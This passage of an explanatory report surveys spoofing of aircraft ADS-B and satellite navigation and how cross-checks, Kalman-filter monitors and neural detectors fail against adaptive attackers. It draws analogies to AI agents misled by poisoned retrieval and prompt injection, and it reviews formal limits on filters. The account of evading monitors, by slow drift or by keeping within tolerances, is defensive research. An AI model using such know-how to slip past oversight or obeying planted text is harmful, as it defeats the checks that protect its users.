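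Senn and colleagues later tested two commercial systems, using nine ground stations at five sites. They sent the false signals inside shielded boxes to keep them away from real air traffic. The earlier method unexpectedly failed against both systems because it imitated only ADS-B messages. The systems also used the replies that transponders send to radar, and one computed positions from those replies alone. When the researchers imitated all the relevant messages consistently, invented aircraft appeared on both systems. At least 80% of the positions that each system computed were within about 200 metres of where the researchers intended. Both manufacturers confirmed that timing alone could not separate the false messages from real ones.

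The extra messages protected the systems only until the attackers found out about them, because anyone who can imitate one kind of transponder message can learn to imitate the others. The first failure therefore shouldn't count as a success for cross-checking. One manufacturer plans to compare positions calculated from radar replies with those in ADS-B reports, mainly to improve availability. This comparison would probably do little against the adapted attack, which already makes the two positions agree.

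Changing the track of a real aircraft was harder than inventing a fake aircraft. The real aircraft kept transmitting, so the systems received two sets of messages under one identity, and the displayed track jumped back and forth or wandered between the real and false positions. One system removed the mark that showed the position as verified. The attack was easy to detect, but neither system could tell which track was real.

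Moser and colleagues' remedy was to measure the signals' frequency and their small, rapid variations in phase. Radio transmitters differ slightly in both, so a message sent by several devices carries traces of all of them. With the devices tested, a detector based on these traces raised no false alarms and missed fewer than 1% of attacks, though an attacker who designed signals to evade it might do better. Still, the second manufacturer in Senn and colleagues' study also found physical differences, apart from timing, between the false signals and real ones.

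Hiding or moving some of the receivers can also help, because an attacker who tailors a signal to each receiver needs to know where they are. Capkun, Srivastava and Cagalj propose this in *Securing Localization With Hidden and Mobile Base Stations*. A hidden receiver would pick up false signals timed for somewhere else, and its measurements would not fit the invented position. Since receivers used for multilateration don't have to transmit, an attacker can't find them by listening. However, aviation ground stations are usually in exposed places, where coverage is best, so hiding them may reduce their range.

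Schäfer shows that movement also avoids the clock problem, because a receiver can compare the intervals between messages instead of their exact arrival times. The sender's and receiver's clocks then need not show the same time, as long as each runs steadily. If an aircraft flying straight towards a receiver at 250 metres a second sends two messages one second apart, the second message travels 250 metres less, so the gap between arrivals is about 0.8 microseconds shorter than a second.

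### How many corrupted sources are too many

In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied a system that has p sensors and follows known linear equations. They proved that if an attacker can replace the readings of a fixed set of q sensors with any values, no method can always recover the system's true state when q is at least half of p.

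Suppose an aircraft has four altimeters, two reading 3,000 metres and two reading 5,000. An attacker may have corrupted either pair, and the readings would be the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which pair was corrupted.

Keeping corrupted sensors below half the total is necessary but not always sufficient, because the check can only use sensors that give information about the disputed quantity. An aircraft may have ten sensors, but if only two give information about altitude, one corrupted altimeter is enough to put the altitude in doubt. The basic theorem also assumes perfect measurements. Real sensors are noisy, so a check has to tolerate small disagreements, and an attacker can get false readings past it by keeping them within that tolerance.

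A stricter limit applies when several parties must agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to other generals, who then exchange messages about it. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal generals must follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, that plan must be the one the commander ordered. The paper assumes that every message arrives and that each general knows who sent it. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can meet both requirements only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors.

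With three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement. Suppose the commander orders you to attack, and the third general tells you that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the third general is lying, and you can't tell which. If orders are signed, the third general can't forge an order to retreat. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the loyal generals can find out by comparing them. With signed messages, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

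The table gives the smallest number of sources or participants needed for each task. The middle two columns apply when every source reports the same fact directly and honest sources make no errors.

| Corrupted | To notice that something is wrong | To work out the right answer | For separate parties to agree without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

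The limits in the middle columns apply to a single agent comparing sources. The last column applies when several agents pass reports to one another and must agree on one decision. Signing those reports would stop a dishonest agent from misquoting the others, but not from lying about its own observations.

These limits are useful only to someone who knows the maximum number of sources that could be corrupted. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) presents a method that starts with no trusted signal and cross-checks satellite positions against terrestrial networks and motion data. The method still depends on the assumption that some of these sources remain uncorrupted.

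### Mixing protected and open signals

Authenticated navigation signals are still scarce, so a receiver might use a few of them to check many open ones. Ardizzon, Crosara and colleagues (2024), in *On Mixing Authenticated and Non-Authenticated Signals Against GNSS Spoofing*, worked out how much freedom this leaves an attacker. They assumed the authentication covered the ranging signals themselves, so the attacker could not forge the protected signals at all.

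One proposed check uses the slight difference between GPS time and Galileo time. A receiver can learn this offset from a trusted source. It then combines protected signals from one system and open signals from the other in a single calculation, which gives its position and a separate clock error for each system. If the difference between the two clock errors doesn't match the known offset, the receiver raises an alarm.

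This check tests only one number, while the attacker can change many. Let N_O be the number of open signals and M the number of satellite systems. Ardizzon and colleagues proved that the number of independent ways to alter the open signals without affecting the check is

N_O − M + 1

With five open signals and two systems, the attacker has four numbers to adjust. A position has only three coordinates, so four numbers are generally enough to choose where the receiver will appear to be. Each extra open signal normally makes the position more accurate, but it also gives the attacker another number to adjust.

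The researchers tested this on ten minutes of real measurements from eight satellites, recorded in Padua. They treated three of the satellites as protected and altered the measurements from the other five in software. This moved the computed position about 1.7 km, to a square elsewhere in the city, and the check could not distinguish the altered measurements from the originals. Larger displacements were easier to detect, especially beyond 10 km. But even at 25.5 km and with very little noise, catching 99% of attacks meant also rejecting about 88% of genuine positions.

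A second check is for stationary receivers that use satellites only to tell the time. Such a receiver can compare its computed position with its known location. But with at least four open signals, an attacker can change the time without changing the computed position.

Ardizzon and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's position and which satellites are in view. They also assume that the receiver applies no other checks, or that the attacker can fool them. A receiver that also tested whether each protected range fitted the final position would probably restrict the attacker more. With only three protected signals, however, it could not compute a position from those signals alone.

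An agent that mixes signed and unsigned documents could make a similar mistake, though this is an inference from the radio result. Suppose the agent confirms that several unsigned pages about a supplier give the same postal address as a signed contract, and then takes the supplier's bank details from those pages. The matching address is not evidence that the bank details are correct. The agent should take the bank details from the signed contract or else treat them as unverified.

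### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose an agent asks three sources a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority. Each source is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two sources are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If all three copy the same original, the error rate stays at 10% because they are always right or wrong together. It also stays at 10% if only the second source copies the first, because those two always form a majority and the third never affects the result.

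These figures apply only to accidental errors, because an attacker doesn't make errors at random. If the attacker writes one of the three sources, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. That is worse than relying on one honest source, although the agent may not know which source is honest. If the attacker writes two, they decide the result every time.

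However many sources an agent checks, they reduce accidental errors only if they are independent, and they stop an attacker only if the attacker can't control the content of most of them.

### Why counting web pages is not counting sources

In the proofs above, the set of participants is fixed. But on many networks, one person can join under many names and turn a minority into a majority. This is a Sybil attack. Strohmeier and colleagues warn that it is possible even within multilateration if communication between the receivers is unsecured. Dishonest receivers can then report false arrival times, so the attacker doesn't need to fool honest ones by radio.

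Crowdsourcing can give a cross-check many more sources, but some of them may belong to attackers. Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues (2017) propose verifying air traffic messages with a very widely distributed collection of receivers. The OpenSky Network had more than 1,000 sensors by 2018, and an attacker would struggle to send a convincing signal to hundreds of receivers at once. But Baege, Schaller and colleagues, in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, do not fully trust the network's sensors, because an attacker could easily register their own.

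Senn and colleagues estimate that their attack costs around $1,500 per targeted receiver, and the attacker must also choose sites and synchronise the transmitters. By contrast, an extra web page or reviewer account costs almost nothing, so requiring five sources instead of three hinders someone attacking an agent much less than someone attacking a multilateration system.

Honest sites make the attacker's job even easier when they copy a false claim. Suppose the false claim about the discontinued kettle starts as a single forum post. A shopping blog repeats it, and two buying guides copy the blog. An agent that looks for confirmation finds four pages that agree, although the attacker wrote only one. Tests of poisoned retrieval have begun to measure how many planted documents an agent's search tool has to return before the agent accepts a false claim.

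Copies are sometimes easy to spot because they share wording or link to the same original. But a rewritten copy may look like independent reporting, and language models have made rewriting very easy. Different domain names are weak evidence of independence, since one person can own them all.

The agent's own tools can also make otherwise separate sources dependent on each other. If every page comes through one search engine, an attacker who can influence its rankings can influence which sources the agent compares. A second model that reviews the first one's answer may catch mistakes in reasoning. But if both models read the same false page, they can easily make the same mistake, and the second model adds no evidence about whether the page is true.

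### Checks that add independence

An agent can count sources better by asking what an attacker would have to control to falsify them all in the same way. If controlling one forum, account or transmitter would be enough, they count as one source, however many pages or signals there are. This rule is also an inference from the radio research, and an agent can apply it only where it can trace a claim to its origin. Where it can't, it should not assume that two pages are independent.

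Against radio spoofing, the clearest gain comes from adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, so a false satellite signal can't affect them directly. But their errors grow over time, and navigation systems often correct them using satellite positions, so a spoofer can still affect them indirectly. Primary radar is a good check on ADS-B because it doesn't rely on the aircraft's transponder.

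Some agents can use a different sensor too. A warehouse agent that gets a message saying a delivery has arrived could check a weight sensor or a camera that the sender can't control. Most office tasks involve nothing physical to measure, so the agent has to find an independent record instead.

An authoritative register is one such record. For the kettle, it would be the manufacturer's product list, which someone posting in a forum can't edit. For an aircraft's identity, it would be the national aircraft register. A register is an independent source only for the facts its keeper verifies. A company register may be reliable about whether a company exists and still contain an address that the company supplied and nobody checked.

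The agent or its user can also check with the party concerned. If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, someone can call the supplier on a number already in the company's records. Calling a number from the email would be pointless, since the sender could answer. Even the number on record won't help if the attacker has taken over the supplier's phone line or works for the supplier, but both are much harder than sending an email.

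These checks take time, so, like signature requirements, they suit decisions where a mistake would be serious. The agent also needs a rule for what to do when its sources disagree. With three independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, requiring all three to agree would cut wrong answers from 2.8% under a majority vote to 0.1%. But the sources would disagree 27% of the time, and the agent would then have to stop or ask its user. An attacker who controlled one source could also block the agent at will by contradicting the other two. That delay is probably acceptable for a large payment, but most users choosing a kettle would prefer an answer with a note about the disagreement.

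## What plausibility monitoring can and cannot detect

Even when a message has no signature and no second source can confirm it, a receiver can check whether it is believable. Fixed rules flag anything outside set limits, such as a speed that no airliner can reach. Statistical monitors predict the next message and raise an alarm if the real one differs too much. Both are easy to add because they run in software on data the receiver already has, but they can only catch an attacker who sends something unusual.

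### Fixed rules

Suppose an aircraft reports a position 200 km from the one it reported ten seconds earlier. It would have had to fly at 72,000 km/h, about 80 times an airliner's cruising speed. A monitor with a simple speed limit would reject the report. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, looks for GNSS spoofing in ADS-B data with a similar rule, which counts the speed between two reported positions as an anomaly if it is physically impossible.

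Strohmeier and colleagues list other rules of this kind. A monitor can flag an aircraft that suddenly appears in the middle of a receiver's range, one that reports a position beyond that range, or one that isn't following any flight plan. It can also flag an area with too many aircraft. None of these signs proves an attack. For example, an aircraft may suddenly appear in mid-range because it has come out from behind a mountain.

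A broken rule also doesn't show who is at fault. The 200 km jump could be a forgery or an honest report from a spoofed airliner. Strohmeier and colleagues consider it reasonable to discard physically impossible messages, which would reduce the load on the system. That is sensible for forgeries, but a controller still needs to know when a real airliner is reporting the wrong position.

An attacker who knows the plausibility rules can keep a false track within them. A track that cruises at 850 km/h, turns gently and stays at a normal altitude breaks no speed or altitude limit. A flight-plan check would catch it if no such flight existed, or if it strayed far enough from a real flight's route. But flights often leave their planned routes because of weather or traffic, so the check has to allow some deviation, and the attacker can keep the false track within that margin.

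### Predictions and residuals

A statistical monitor can catch smaller errors because it compares each report with what that particular aircraft should be doing. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's position and velocity. It predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, write the difference, or residual, as

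z = y − Cx̂

Here y is the measurement, x̂ is the predicted state and C converts the state into the measurement it should produce. Without an attack, the residuals in their model average zero and follow a normal distribution with covariance

Σ = CPCᵀ + R

The first term comes from uncertainty in the prediction (P is its error covariance), and R is the sensor's own noise. A standard test raises an alarm when

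zᵀΣ⁻¹z > τ

where τ is the threshold. For a single measurement, this is the square of the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the report, so τ = 9 means an alarm at three standard deviations.

The false-alarm rate p_F is the probability of an alarm when there is no attack, and the detection rate p_D is the probability of an alarm during an attack. Raising the threshold lowers both. The table shows the effect for a monitor that receives two reports a second with independent errors and whose residuals normally have a standard deviation of 30 metres.

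| Alarm threshold | False alarms per aircraft | Chance of catching a 60 m error in one report | Chance of catching a 150 m error in one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | About 19 an hour | 16% | 98% |
| 120 m | About one every 2 hours | 2% | 84% |
| 150 m | About one every 240 hours | 0.1% | 50% |

No threshold in the table is good at catching a 60-metre error, because errors of that size are too common in honest reports.

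A patient attacker can shift the estimated position by much more than 60 metres, because the filter updates its estimate with each report it accepts. Strohmeier and colleagues describe an attack that blocks the genuine signal and sends positions that are only slightly wrong, so each false report moves the next prediction a little in the attacker's favour. If the error grew by one metre with each report, the filter could treat it as a small change in velocity, and the position would be 7.2 km out after an hour. They attribute this weakness to the filter's reliance on comparatively little past data. The filter still catches impossible manoeuvres and makes an attack much more complex.

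### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's detection rate does not give the probability that an alarm is real. That also depends on the base rate q, the share of messages that are spoofed:

P(spoofed | alarm) = p_D·q / [p_D·q + p_F·(1 − q)]

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of spoofed messages and raises false alarms on 0.5% of genuine ones. If one message in a million is spoofed, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real, but if one in a hundred is spoofed, about two in three alarms are real.

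In airspace with 1,000 aircraft, each sending two reports a second, this monitor would raise ten false alarms every second. If one message in a million were spoofed, a spoofed message would arrive about every eight minutes, and no controller could find it among the thousands of false alarms.

Detecting more attacks hardly helps, because even with 100% detection only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required rate may be unattainable in some cases.

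One remedy is to wait for more evidence, for example by raising an alarm only after three suspicious messages in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about one in eight million, and detection would fall only to 97%. But errors often aren't independent, since a faulty transponder may send bad reports for the whole flight.

EASA combines evidence from several aircraft for a similar reason. ADS-B reports include an integrity value from 0 to 11, where 11 means the position is accurate to within 7.5 metres and 0 means it could be more than 20 nautical miles out. EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad, but it takes bad values as a sign of jamming only if several aircraft in the same area report them. Each aircraft must also have sent good values for long enough earlier in the flight, which helps exclude faulty equipment. This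 works well for mapping interference over days, but a pilot can't wait for other aircraft to confirm that the position on the screen is wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a filter checks every tool result for planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If a task involves 20 results and the errors are independent, the filter will interrupt about 18% of tasks that contain no attack. Raising the threshold for flagging a result would interrupt fewer of these tasks but let more attacks through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined one detector that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another.

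### How much damage an undetected attack can do

A monitor that misses an attack may still limit the damage, because staying undetected restricts what the attacker can do. Bai and colleagues worked out this limit for a system that follows linear equations with random noise. Their attacker knows the system's equations, sees the commands it would normally receive and replaces them. The defender may use any detection method, so the result doesn't depend on a particular test.

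An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. For less stealthy attacks, a number ε measures how quickly evidence of the attack builds up. If a detector must catch the attack with some fixed high probability, its false-alarm rate can fall no faster than roughly e^(−εk) as the number of measurements k grows. When ε is small, the defender needs a long time to be sure.

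For a system with one measured output, they proved that

E_attack ≤ E_normal + (δ − 1)·Σ

where E is the long-run mean squared error of the predicted measurement, Σ is the normal variance of the residual, and δ is the larger solution of δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ.

Suppose again that the residual's standard deviation is 30 metres. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can add an error of about 14 metres, and the defender needs roughly 460 measurements to bring the false-alarm rate down to 1%. At two measurements a second, that takes almost four minutes. With ε = 0.1, the added error rises to about 26 metres, but the defender needs only about 23 seconds. Increasing ε tenfold therefore less than doubles the error, while the defender reaches the same false-alarm rate in a tenth of the time. A strictly stealthy attacker has ε = 0 and cannot add any error.

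This is encouraging for the defender, but the proof covers false commands and assumes that the sensor readings are genuine. A GNSS spoofer falsifies those readings. Suppose an autopilot keeps an aircraft on a straight course using satellite positions alone. If the false position drifts slowly to the left, the autopilot steers right to compensate. The reported position stays on course while the aircraft moves further off it, so a monitor that checks only reported positions has nothing unusual to detect.

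*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) proves that in some nonlinear systems, an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can remain almost undetectable while driving the true state arbitrarily far from where it should be. The limit that Bai and colleagues found therefore does not hold for undetected attacks in general.

In the linear case, better models and sensors reduce the error that an attacker can add at a given level of exposure. The extra squared error is proportional to Σ, so halving the residual's standard deviation also halves the error. Against false sensor readings, an independent measurement helps more than a better prediction. If an inertial system drifts by no more than 2 km in an hour, a comparison with it would expose the 7.2 km error from the slow attack. An attacker could still hide an error of up to about 2 km, and more if the inertial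 system had been using the false positions to correct itself.

Independent measurements can also reveal a small error if it persists. Strohmeier and colleagues describe a test that compares many claimed positions with separate estimates of the sender's location. If each estimate has a random error of 200 metres, the average of 100 independent estimates has an error of about 20 metres. A constant false offset of 100 metres would be hard to see in one comparison but obvious in the average.

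Some attacks may not be worth detecting. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) defines an attack as effective only if it raises the variance of the estimation error above its normal level. Its method checks for such attacks using estimates from different subsets of sensors. This definition is useful for setting a threshold because the operator can start from the largest error the user can tolerate instead of trying to catch every false message.

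### The case for many cheap checks

Strohmeier and colleagues argue that having to satisfy many plausibility checks at once raises an attacker's risk of triggering an alarm, as well as the cost and complexity of the attack. For example, a forger on the ground can easily invent a smooth track, but it is harder to make the signal's strength and direction change as they would for a moving aircraft, especially at several receivers. Strohmeier and colleagues don't claim that these checks give perfect security.

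The benefit of combining checks depends on how much the attacker knows. If ten independent checks each caught 20% of careless attacks, only about 11% would get past all of them. But an attacker who knew all ten might be able to design one message that passed every time. Each check also adds false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest messages, about 5% of honest messages would trigger at least one.

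For this reason, Strohmeier and colleagues say that most red flags should lead to further investigation rather than automatic rejection. Used this way, the checks are worthwhile because many attackers are careless or poorly equipped, and a check that takes almost no effort to run can stop them. The operator can also use the results to decide when to run a slower check, such as asking a controller to compare the track with radar.

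### Numbers and free text

Some of what an agent reads can be checked for plausibility, as a position report can. A timestamp shouldn't be in the future, a delivery can't arrive before it was dispatched, and a supplier's monthly invoice may always have been between €900 and €1,500. Ordinary software can check these limits without involving the model, and can stop the payment if a false invoice comes in for €150,000.

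A false invoice for €1,450 would pass the check, as does the false track that stays within normal flight limits. The check still limits the loss on each payment, and a monthly cap would limit the total. The operator also needs to keep the range from following recent invoices too closely, because an attacker could otherwise raise the amount by a few per cent each month and the monitor would adapt to each increase, as the Kalman filter does to a slow drift. These comparisons with agents are inferences from the radio research.

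Free text has no equivalent of an aircraft's maximum speed against which a monitor could check a claim. The false review in the kettle example says that a product has gone out of production, which often happens to real products. A statistical monitor can measure how improbable a text's wording is, but a false sentence can be worded as ordinarily as a true one. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a filter based on improbable wording missed all 3,000 fluent attack prompts at every threshold tried.

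There is also no agreed model of normal text. A request to change a delivery address may be routine in one company's inbox and very suspicious in another's. An operator can build a narrower model for one task, but an agent with more varied work will have to accept a greater number of unusual messages.

### Formal limits on detecting planted text

Since 2025, several papers have tried to prove that no filter can reliably separate planted text from honest text. The results depend heavily on their assumptions.

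The simplest comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Suppose an agent receives an email saying that the head of department has approved a travel refund. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. If everything the agent can observe is identical in the two cases, it must pay with the same probability p in both. Its chance of paying the attacker is p, its chance of refusing the honest claim is 1 − p, and

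p + (1 − p) = 1

Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. This argument is of the same kind as Narula and Humphreys's proof about delayed signals and applies to both planted data and planted instructions.

The title suggests more than the theorem proves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such a pair of cases exists in every deployment. If the agent can look up the approval in a record that the attacker can't edit, the two cases are no longer identical and the theorem doesn't apply. They expect the problem to persist because attackers can invent an open-ended range of situations, while each verification method covers only some of them. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will use agents and the theorem doesn't prove it.

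Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, look inside the model. A language model turns both trusted and untrusted text into vectors and processes them together. If half the vectors come from each source, the lowest possible error in telling which source a vector came from is

P_e = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

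For individual words, the overlap is certain because a word like "the" starts with the same vector wherever it comes from. In later layers, the vectors also reflect context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the two sets still overlap. Their conclusion depends on that assumption, and it doesn't cover systems that keep trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or leave decisions about tools to software outside the model.

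Filters can also miss malicious prompts if they use much less computation than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly but opening it takes a long computation. A powerful model has time to open the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt.

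The proof shows that such models can exist if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, so the result doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use today. It does rule out a guarantee that a small, fast filter can protect every model.

### Checking actions instead of text

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies filters on what a model writes, not on what it reads. It proves that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when the policy it enforces is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks the policy. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would eventually do something harmful is not, so every filter for such programs makes infinitely many mistakes.

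Those mistakes could be extremely rare in practice, because the proof gives no minimum average error. Exact filtering is also possible in principle when outputs have a maximum length. More usefully for agents, Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. Software could therefore block every payment above €1,000 without determining whether the email that led to it was honest, but that rule would not catch a mistaken payment of €900.

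*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a rule that permanently removes every tool an injected instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. A computer-checked proof shows that this rule meets a formal definition of security without having to recognise the planted text. The proof assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance.

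The drawback is that the agent can no longer act on what it has read. If the tool for adding products to the basket were restricted, the kettle agent could read the reviews and recommend a kettle, but the user would have to add it to the basket. The false review could still lead the agent to recommend the wrong kettle.

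## Experiments on receivers, vehicles and pilots

Researchers have tested how real receivers, vehicles and pilots behave when someone sends them false data, which proofs about the limits of a check can't show. In most of these tests, the attacker didn't try to evade the specific defence, so the success rates may not hold against an attacker who does.

### Forged messages in the laboratory

Costin and Francillon connected a transmitter to a hobbyist-grade ADS-B receiver by cable, so that no false signal went out over the air. The receiver accepted messages they had recorded and replayed, and messages they had made up. Schäfer, Lenders and Martinovic published another experimental analysis in 2013. Ying, Mazer and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks*, cite both studies as evidence that a moderately skilled attacker could carry out such attacks.

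Testing a receiver on a bench can show that the ADS-B protocol doesn't stop forgeries, but not whether a control centre with radar and flight plans would act on them. Costin and Francillon asked whether false messages would be enough to confuse pilots or controllers into dangerous manoeuvres, which their experiment could not determine.

### Detectors and unfamiliar attacks

Ying and colleagues built SODA, a detector made of two neural networks. The first examines the raw waveform of each message for signs that it came from a software-controlled radio instead of an aircraft's transponder. The second predicts which aircraft sent the message and compares that prediction with the address in the message.

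The data for the first network included 18,675 genuine messages recorded outdoors and about 45,800 false ones, some produced over a cable and some in an anechoic chamber, a shielded room that absorbs radio echoes. The network detected 99.34% of the false messages and raised false alarms on 0.43% of the genuine ones. If spoofing were rare, most alarms would be false even at that low false-alarm rate.

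Ying and colleagues trained the network on all three kinds of attack in the test, and trained other versions on only some of them. The table shows the share of each kind that these versions detected.

| Attacks used in training | Genuine message content sent again | Recorded signal played back | Invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 99.7% | 11.7% | 96.3% |
| Recorded signals only | 38.6% | 99.1% | 55.2% |
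| Invented aircraft only | 21.8% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Message content and invented aircraft | 99.9% | 13.6% | 100% |
| All three | 99.4% | 98.3% | 100% |

A neural network trained without any played-back recordings missed at least 86% of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model does not generally work on unknown attacks and needs varied training data. The prompt-injection detector that Liu examined had a similar weakness.

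The 99.34% figure may also be too high because all the genuine messages came from outdoors and all the false ones from a cable or a shielded room, so the network may partly have learned to recognise the setting. A test with false messages sent outdoors would settle this, but it would be illegal or dangerous in most places.

In a test with 238 aircraft, SODA's second network identified the right aircraft for 96.66% of messages. About one genuine message in 30 would therefore appear to come from an impostor. At two messages a second, each aircraft would cause a false alarm about every 15 seconds, so an operator would have to wait for repeated mismatches before acting.

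Other detectors check the reported flight path. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (Habler and Shabtai, 2017) describes a neural network trained to compress and then reconstruct sequences of 15 messages from normal flights. The network reconstructs unfamiliar sequences badly, and a large enough error triggers an alarm. The study used 417 flights on six routes, with a separate model for each route, and altered 70 consecutive messages in each test flight. The models detected every attack, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.3%.

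Detection was immediate when Habler and Shabtai added random noise or substituted part of another route. It was much slower when they made the reported altitude drift a further 400 feet from the true value with each message. The first alarm then came after an average of 26 to 37 messages, depending on the route and the direction of the drift, when the reported altitude was already more than 10,000 feet wrong. Controllers often keep airliners only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so an alarm that late would be of little use.

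*New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues, 2025) tested slower drifts, including one of 82 feet per message. The best model first learned to predict genuine traffic and then trained on labelled attacks. Its reported F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 98.9% on kinds of attack it had trained on and 91.0% on a new kind.

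That new attack froze an aircraft's position and set its speed to zero. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so a simple speed rule would catch this attack every time. The 91.0% score is therefore weak evidence that the model would catch a subtle new kind of attack. The test data was also split equally among genuine samples and three kinds of attack, so the score would be lower in ordinary traffic.

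The model was also slow to reach a decision. It examined 50 messages at a time, and the data had one message every ten seconds, so each decision drew on about eight minutes of flight. Processing added another 7.26 seconds. An altitude that drifted throughout those eight minutes would be off by 4,100 feet by the end.

A location check doesn't need examples of attacks to train on. In *A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks*, Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2016) divided the airspace into a grid and calculated when a message from each square should reach each receiver. To locate a sender, their software finds the five squares whose expected differences in arrival time best match the measured ones, then averages the squares' positions. It flags an aircraft whose reported position is too far from this estimate for too long.

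The check raised no false alarms on 1,341 genuine flights, but its thresholds were chosen so that none of those same flights exceeded them. One threshold, for example, was an average error of 500 metres over 15 messages. Even with new flights, zero false alarms in 1,341 would be compatible with a true rate of about one flight in 450.

Strohmeier and colleagues also simulated two attackers. One was on the ground, about 78 km on average from the position it claimed, and the check detected it within 15 messages. The other was a real aircraft that reported a track diverging from its true one by 10 to 45 degrees. The check detected that in fewer than 40 messages, which would take about 40 seconds if half the messages never arrived.

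Receiver coverage limits this method. In the full dataset, only 14% of messages reached three or more of the eight receivers. With two receivers, the estimated positions were off by 27 km on average, which is far too much for a 500-metre threshold.

None of these four tests included an attacker who knew the detector and shaped messages to pass it. The attacker in Ying and colleagues' study came closest. That attacker knew the protocol and the ground station's location and imitated the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by an aircraft's movement, but did not try to imitate what SODA was trained to recognise. In the location test, both attackers transmitted from a single point, but coordinated transmitters like those in Moser and colleagues' work could probably produce the arrival times needed to pass the check.

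### Why sensor fusion followed the false signal

Research on self-driving cars compares careless and adaptive attackers more clearly. Many of these cars combine GPS with inertial sensors and LiDAR, a laser scan of the surroundings that the car matches to a stored map. Engineers generally expected this sensor fusion to defeat GPS spoofing, because the car's position estimate no longer depended on GPS alone. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation on the fusion software in Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system already used in robotaxis.

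The study first measured the largest sideways error that false GPS positions could cause at different moments in a recorded drive. The error was under 50 cm in 71% of cases, and a car would need to be more than 90 cm off course to leave the road, so combining GPS with other sensors did provide real protection. But in a few cases the error grew exponentially and exceeded two metres.

The cause lies in how the software's Kalman filter weighs its inputs. For a single coordinate, the fraction of each difference that the filter adds to its estimate is

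K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the current estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. The filter treats a measurement as an outlier if it is more than about 1.96·√(P + R) from the estimate.

Suppose GPS and LiDAR positions both have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a false GPS position is 40 cm to the left of the car. If the filter's estimate has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the outlier limit is 22 cm, so the filter rejects the false position. But if noise has raised the estimate's standard deviation to 20 cm, the limit is 44 cm, so the filter accepts the false position and moves its estimate 32 cm to the left.

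Accepting a measurement also lowers the filter's uncertainty, in this case to about 9 cm. The next LiDAR position is correct, but the filter rejects it as an outlier because it is 32 cm from the new estimate and the limit is now 26 cm.

These numbers are illustrative, but Shen and colleagues found this take-over effect in the Apollo software when ordinary sensor noise and algorithm errors made the filter's uncertainty relatively high. The result also fits the earlier limit on corrupted sensors, because the car had only two direct sources for its position on the map, GPS and LiDAR, and one was false.

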